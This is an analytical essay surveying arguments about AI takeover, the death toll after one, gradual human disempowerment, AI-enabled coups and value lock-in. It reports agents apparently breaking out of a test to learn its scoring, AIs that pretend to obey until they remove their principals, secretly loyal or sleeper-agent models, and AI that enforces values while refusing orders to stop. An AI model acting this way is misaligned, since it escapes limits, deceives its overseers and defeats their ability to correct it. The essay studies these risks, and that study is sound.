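These experiments mostly measure what a model says, and a model that writes a cruel answer doesn't necessarily have a plan to hurt anyone. It may be playing a part that it would drop in a different conversation. That is some comfort while people can switch the model off, but a very powerful model playing the same part could do as much harm as one that really felt hatred. The experiments also began with deliberately harmful data, so the rates of 20 and 50 per cent don't measure how often ordinary training produces a hostile model. The experiments do show that malice can arise by accident, which the older theory had made seem very unlikely.

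### Models that have read our books

Yudkowsky's argument about the punch assumed that an AI starts as a blank slate. In a footnote, he considered an exception, a fairly stupid AI that might quickly find the idea of punching back in its memories of human literature. He thought an AI with so little sense of context might just as easily burst into tears and accuse its attacker of not loving it.

That exception now describes how developers build AI. Language models learn from text full of revenge, jealousy and ambition, so nobody has to reinvent these motives. The same text is full of kindness, boredom and arguments about how to live. A model that can explain why endless repetition would be dreary already represents the idea that *Value is Fragile* warned a machine would lack. Training on human text therefore makes a pure paperclip maximiser less likely, but makes both cruelty and partly human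 values more likely.

It is hard to say how much more likely, because an AI can represent a value without acting on it. The pi-calculating AI would also understand kindness if it had to predict what people would do. The emergent misalignment experiments give some evidence of this, since a small amount of additional training changed how the models acted, even though they had presumably kept most of what they knew about decent behaviour.

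Learning from text is also only the first stage of training. Developers then reward models for completing tasks, and the reward may have little to do with kindness. In August 2026 METR reported that OpenAI agents that had broken out of a test seemed to have done so mainly to understand how the test was scored. This looks much more like the traffic controller than like a machine that hates people. It was a single incident, and better safeguards might prevent the next one, but the indifference theory predicts this sort of behaviour.

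The balance between training on human writing and training on rewards may matter more than the size of the model. If companies build the first AGI with far more reward training, the habits it learned from human writing might survive only where they don't lower its score. Researchers could test for this by repeatedly giving a model tasks during training in which treating someone decently lowers its score. If the model becomes less decent over time, even though it can still explain what decency requires, then training on human writing offers much less protection than people would expect from talking to it.

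## Whether people would survive and keep a say

The claim that the first artificial general intelligence would settle the future treats several possible losses as one. People could die, they could survive with no influence over events, or a few of them could keep all the influence and decide for everyone else. A system that had learned a little decency from human writing might spare people without leaving them in charge.

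In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse reject the "all or nothing" view that people will either fail to align superintelligence and lose everything, or succeed and then use it to solve their other problems. A superintelligence that did exactly what its owner wanted could still leave almost everyone else powerless.

### Why an indifferent AI might kill people

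In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Soares asks why an AI that doesn't care about people at all wouldn't just leave them alone. His first answer is that plants and animals contain energy, which the AI would have a reason to harvest whenever it got back more than it used. Even if it left living things alone, it might surround the Sun with solar collectors, and the Earth would freeze.

People would also be a threat to the AI, because they could build another superintelligence. Soares thinks it would be easier for the AI to kill everyone than to watch them all closely enough to stop them.

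A sceptic might point out that people haven't killed all the cows. Soares replies that we keep cows because we can't yet turn the same materials into something more useful to us. Horse numbers fell steeply after the car was invented, and the horses that remain are kept because some people like them. Similarly, an AI might trade with people only until it could rearrange their atoms into a better trading partner.

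The growth of industry could make the energy argument urgent. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, people produce energy equal to about 0.01 per cent of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Solar panels on less than 2 per cent of the oceans or deserts could provide a hundred times as much, so there would be plenty of room at first. But going from 0.01 per cent to 100 per cent takes only a little over thirteen doublings. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that robots building robots could double industrial output every few years or even months. At one doubling a year, within fourteen years industry would need as much energy as all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Industry could then take the sunlight that people's crops need, even without any hostility to people.

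### The price of sparing everyone

Christiano replied under Soares's post that billions of deaths after an AI takeover were about 50 per cent likely, not 99 per cent. He guessed that killing people would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth of the resources it could eventually obtain. Most of that gain would come from avoiding delay, since keeping the Earth habitable might slow the AI's expansion by something like a month. A trillionth of humanity's own resources is about $100 a year, and Christiano pointed out that people would spend far more than that to protect the environment, or to avoid killing strangers they hardly care about.

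If keeping people alive takes so few resources, even a very slight preference for doing so would outweigh the gain from killing them. The same reasoning applies to the threat people might pose. Another reader calculated that running several superintelligent guards for each person would not take much energy compared with keeping that person alive.

A bargain might also be enough. Christiano suggests that people could run simulations of AIs that wrongly believe they have won a war against humanity, and reward the ones that behave kindly. An AI that couldn't be sure it was outside such a simulation would have some reason to be kind. This works only if someone somewhere is able and willing to run the simulations, and if the AI takes seriously the possibility that it is in one.

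In his answer, Soares accepted that an AI might well care a little about something that resembles people. But he thought it would probably replace them with a version it liked better, which he would count as killing them, just as people who preserve a wilderness might want to redesign its animals to stop them suffering. He also stressed that his post was only about a completely indifferent AI, and that making an AI care even slightly would be almost as hard as solving all of alignment. He allowed that some people might get a small future, perhaps in a zoo kept by aliens, but he thought this mattered little compared with losing the rest of the universe.

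Christiano is more convincing about how few resources an AI would need to spare people. If it would need so few, Soares can't rely on the value of people's atoms and has to show that the AI would either have no concern for people or direct that concern at the wrong thing. His point about replacement supports this better than the point about energy, because it applies however few resources people need.

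Christiano's main reason for expecting deaths is war between AI systems. An AI society as a whole would gain almost nothing by expanding a few days sooner, but those days could give one competitor a much larger share of the total. Each might then seize land and energy from people to avoid falling behind. Soares doesn't expect long fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could quickly gain a decisive advantage. If he is right, one of the strongest reasons to expect mass death disappears, and people's survival depends almost entirely on the winner's goals.

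### Greenblatt's estimates

Greenblatt made the most detailed attempt to put numbers on this dispute, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). If AI systems acting against their developers' intentions seized effectively all power, he expects that about half of the people now alive would die, on average, and gives a 25 per cent chance that everyone would.

The largest part of the estimate concerns industrial growth. Greenblatt thinks there is an 85 per cent chance that the AI would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, either because it cared about them or because somebody else would reward it for doing so. He gives a 20 per cent chance that a slight motive wouldn't be enough, because the AI might be in a great hurry, be racing other AIs, or never act on such a low priority. This gives a 68 per cent chance (0.85 × 0.8) that a slight motive exists and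 is enough. He adjusts this upwards because the motive might be strong and because the AI might not want to expand quickly. That leaves about a 25 per cent chance that industrial growth kills a large share of humanity, which includes a 15 per cent chance that it kills everyone.

The takeover itself could also be deadly. A relatively weak AI might need to kill many people to win, for example with a pandemic, and failed attempts by other AIs might kill more. If industry doesn't wipe people out, Greenblatt expects the takeover to kill about a quarter of them on average, with a 5 per cent chance of extinction. He adds 4 per cent for an AI that wants people dead. Together with the chance of extinction from industry, these add up to 24 per cent, which he rounds to 25. In the other 75 per cent of cases he expects about 35 per cent of people to die, so the expected death toll is roughly half of all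 people (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35).

Greenblatt calls these "pretty low-effort notes", and the result depends heavily on his estimate of an 85 per cent chance of at least slight concern for people. One reader put that chance at no more than 10 to 15 per cent. If it is 15 per cent and the 20 per cent figure stays the same, slight concern saves people in only 12 per cent of cases, and industry kills a large share of people in nearly all the others.

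The reader argued that if an AI cared about people in a way they would recognise, that would be a sign that alignment had mostly worked, in which case there probably wouldn't have been a takeover. This is a good reason to lower Greenblatt's figure, because he is estimating the motives of AIs that have already betrayed their developers. But motives can be mixed. Human conquerors have often wanted power badly enough to kill for it and still spared most of the people they conquered. A model trained on human writing might be similar.

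Surviving might not be pleasant. Greenblatt notes that an AI with only a slight motive to keep people alive might put them in a shelter while it boiled the oceans, because saving the people would take fewer resources than saving the planet.

### How people could lose influence without a takeover

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could also lose control without any AI seizing it. Economies and governments serve people partly because people steer them, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and partly because they depend on people. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may matter more.

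A café sells coffee because its customers have money, which most of them earn by working. Pay for labour has stayed at around 60 per cent of American output for over a century, and consumer spending is around 70 per cent. If AI did most of the work, wages and consumer spending would shrink. Businesses would then earn more by supplying AI companies with electricity and chips than by supplying people with coffee.

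Governments need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A country that wants skilled workers has to educate them, and one that wants a loyal army can't treat soldiers' families too badly. States that live on oil revenue need less from their citizens and often give them less say. A government that taxed AI companies and relied on AI police would be in much the same position. It would risk little by taking rights away, because its police wouldn't refuse orders and strikes wouldn't stop the economy.

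Culture has a similar safeguard. A belief that ruins its followers tends to disappear with them, which limits how harmful an ideology can become. If AI systems wrote, spread and read most of what was published, an ideology could flourish without human followers, however much it harmed people.

Competition could bring all of this about without a plot. To keep up with competitors, companies would cut people out of decisions, as in the objection to Drexler's proposal, and a country that keeps human officers in charge of its defences may fear a country that has replaced them with AI. Attempts to repair the damage can also make people more dependent. If the state shares out the wealth that AI produces, people have an income again, but the state now has the economic power over them that they used to have over it.

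Kulveit and colleagues distinguish between relative and absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people might be richer than ever while controlling less and less of what happens. They compare this to the situation of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose art is in some ways more vibrant and widely available than before, but who have little influence over the states they live in. In the absolute case, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people can't afford to live. Kulveit and colleagues also quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who gives a 50 per cent chance that people will gradually hand over control in a way that leads to their extinction, most likely between 2030 and 2040.

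### "What failure looks like"

Christiano had described a gradual loss of control in his 2019 essay *What failure looks like*, and Kulveit and colleagues quote its two main ideas. One is that machine learning makes people better at getting "what we can measure", which could cause a slow catastrophe. For example, a city that trained an AI to reduce reported crime might get one that discouraged people from reporting it. The other is that training can produce "greedy" patterns of behaviour that try to expand their own influence. These could come to dominate a system and then cause a sudden breakdown.

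In both of Christiano's cases, the AI does something that its users didn't really want, so better alignment methods would help. *Gradual Disempowerment* is more pessimistic about technical solutions. In its scenario, every AI could faithfully do what its owner asked, and people would still lose influence because competition would push the owners to ask for the wrong things. This could happen without a breakdown at the end, so people might never see a particular day on which they lost control.

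The two accounts could describe the same future. A government that depended on AI for most of its work would find it hard to switch off systems that had begun to seek influence for themselves, and its only evidence of the problem might be the statistics those systems produced.

### Could ownership, law or AI representatives protect people?

Ownership is the most obvious protection. People own the companies that build AI, and if the law barred AI systems from owning anything, all the profits would still go to people. *Gradual Disempowerment* cites the researcher Beren Millidge, who replies that England's landed aristocrats began the industrial revolution with most of the advantages and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Suppose human owners start with half of all wealth, which grows by 5 per cent a year, while the other half, which AI systems effectively control, grows by 30 per cent. After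 twenty years, the owners would be more than two and a half times as rich but would hold only about 1.4 per cent of all wealth.

The aristocrats didn't starve, though, and many of their descendants are still wealthy. Ownership may therefore protect people reasonably well against poverty, even if it does little to preserve their influence. Its larger weakness is that most people own very little. If AI generated nearly all income and a small minority owned all the AI, humans would still be at the top, but most people would depend on the owners' generosity or on the tax system.

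Tax systems depend on law, and the law gives people votes whether or not anyone needs their work. Democracies already spend heavily on pensioners, who no longer work but do vote, and Norway remained a democracy after it found oil. These examples suggest that a state doesn't stop serving people as soon as it can do without them. But Norway already had strong democratic institutions, and pensioners live among workers and soldiers who expect to grow old themselves. No country has yet tested whether voting rights would last if the government needed almost nobody. Laws are also less useful to people who can't understand them, and Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI-written legislation could become too complex for citizens to follow without AI help.

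That help could itself protect people. *Gradual Disempowerment* suggests "AI delegates" that would represent people's interests and keep up with other AIs. A delegate could read every clause of a new law, negotiate a contract in seconds and warn its user about a bad deal. Delegates would work well against the problem of speed but less well against the loss of bargaining power, because even a brilliant negotiator gets little for a client who has nothing the other side needs. Someone would also have to ensure that rich people's delegates, running on far more computing power, didn't overwhelm everyone else's, and that each delegate served its user instead of the company that made it.

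People might also fight back. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for describing a society that slides into catastrophe without serious opposition. He argues that these scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse, whereas real technological change also provokes movements and conflicts that can slow or reverse it. Just as a sound bank can fail because its customers expect it to and withdraw their money, the belief that superintelligence is near might cause a political upheaval before any such system exists. Jedlička calls this upheaval a "social singularity".

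His criticism is partly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who discuss attempts to resist and explain why these might fail. If some countries gave up the economic benefits of AI to protect their citizens' influence, the most powerful economies might be the ones whose people had the least say. But he is right that such failures aren't inevitable. People have the most power to resist while employers and armies still need them, so early resistance could succeed where the same protest twenty years later would fail. However, a conflict that went badly could frighten a government into replacing its human police sooner.

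### Rule by a few

Somebody might also take control deliberately. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways in which AI could let a plotter do without soldiers and officials who might refuse to help.

The most direct way to seize power with AI is to replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey one person. A head of state could press for military AI that puts his commands above the law. Plotters wouldn't need to replace a whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces didn't intervene.

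AI systems could also have secret loyalties. The head of an AI company might tell the systems that do its research to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation would pass the loyalty on to its successors until some of them were running military equipment, and no one else would need to know. Researchers have trained "sleeper agents", models whose hidden behavior starts only when a signal appears. Davidson and colleagues expect secret loyalties to be hard to detect, especially if the company has better AI than the inspectors.

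Finally, only a few people might have access to the most capable systems. Davidson and colleagues estimate that by 2030 the largest AI company might have enough chips for about 10^23 operations a second. Estimates for a human brain range from 10^13 to 10^17, so if AI were as efficient as the brain, the company could run between a million and ten billion copies. A single executive could have more expert advisers than most governments have staff, and none of these AI advisers would leak information to the press.

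*Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group* (Wiblin, 2025) describes two ways plotters might seize power without an ordinary military coup. A private group could build its own AI-controlled armed forces, or an elected leader could use AI to dismantle the checks on his power while staying in office.

Davidson and colleagues say their argument holds whether or not anyone has solved alignment. If AI reliably does what it is told, it is a better tool for a coup. If it only pretends to obey, the coup may still succeed until the AI removes the people it pretended to serve. They recommend training AI to refuse to help with coups, having outsiders look for secret loyalties, and buying military AI from several suppliers so that nobody controls enough of it to seize power. Chan and colleagues also want citizens and every branch of government to have the means to detect and challenge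 unlawful uses of AI. These measures are most likely to work if adopted early, because someone who already controls the police and the auditors can cancel them.

### Locking in values

Human dictators grow old, and their successors often change course. AI could end this source of change. Davidson and colleagues cite an argument by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) that AGI would make it technically possible to preserve a set of values or institutions indefinitely by building AI systems that keep enforcing them. A ruler could have his AI systems follow his wishes long after his death and refuse any later instruction to stop.

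Permanently fixing one group's values could be a disaster even if those values weren't cruel. If the rulers of 1700 had been able to do this, slavery might still be legal almost everywhere. A well-meaning group today could make equally serious mistakes without knowing it, and nobody afterwards would have the power to correct them.

Lock-in could also happen without a coup, through decisions made too quickly. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect an intelligence explosion to force many hard-to-reverse decisions in quick succession, such as who owns the resources of space and what rights digital beings have. They think a century of technological progress in a decade is likely. At that pace, a government elected for four years would have to deal with forty years of change, and legislators might settle some of these questions badly because they had too little time.

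Economic growth could decide whose values last. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that authoritarian countries might grow faster during an industrial explosion, because they could reinvest more of their output and ignore environmental rules. In one of its examples, an automated factory can build a copy of itself in two years. A country that used three-quarters of its factories this way would have 1.75 times as many every two years, while a country that used half would have 1.5 times as many. If the two started level, the first would have nearly five times as many factories as the second after twenty years. But a democracy could also choose to reinvest heavily for a decade if its voters saw the danger.

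A coup followed by lock-in is a human-directed outcome in the minimal sense that somebody chose it. The future might contain human art and families, and much of what the rulers valued. If the rulers were generous, most people might live very well. But only a few people would have chosen that future, and the rest couldn't vote to change it. The bold claim is wrong about such a world, since something people had chosen would remain.

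### Which losses need a single winner

Humans could go extinct with or without a single takeoff, because either one dominant AI or several AIs fighting over resources could kill everyone. Christiano thinks such a conflict is the more likely cause. A single winner would decide everyone's survival at once, with no rival to stop it. But it would also be under less pressure than competing AIs to take all the farmland, so even slight concern for people would do more to protect them.

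People could lose their influence gradually, without a takeoff. The scenario in *Gradual Disempowerment* requires AI that can eventually replace people in most jobs. It also requires competition, which a single dominant project might reduce. A slow transition would give voters and courts more time to respond, but it would also give everyone time to get used to depending on AI. A fast transition might remove people's bargaining power before they had used it.

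A coup in one country needs only AI good enough to replace the people who would otherwise refuse to help. Davidson and colleagues think the risk is much higher if a single project is far ahead, but still serious if several companies have similar systems. Making the result permanent worldwide is harder, because other powerful countries could intervene as long as they remained independent. One group's values could therefore become the whole world's only if it gained global dominance or its rivals gave way. Davidson and colleagues add that several regimes might instead agree to leave one another alone and have AI enforce the treaty. Each could then keep its own people powerless indefinitely without any of them dominating the world.
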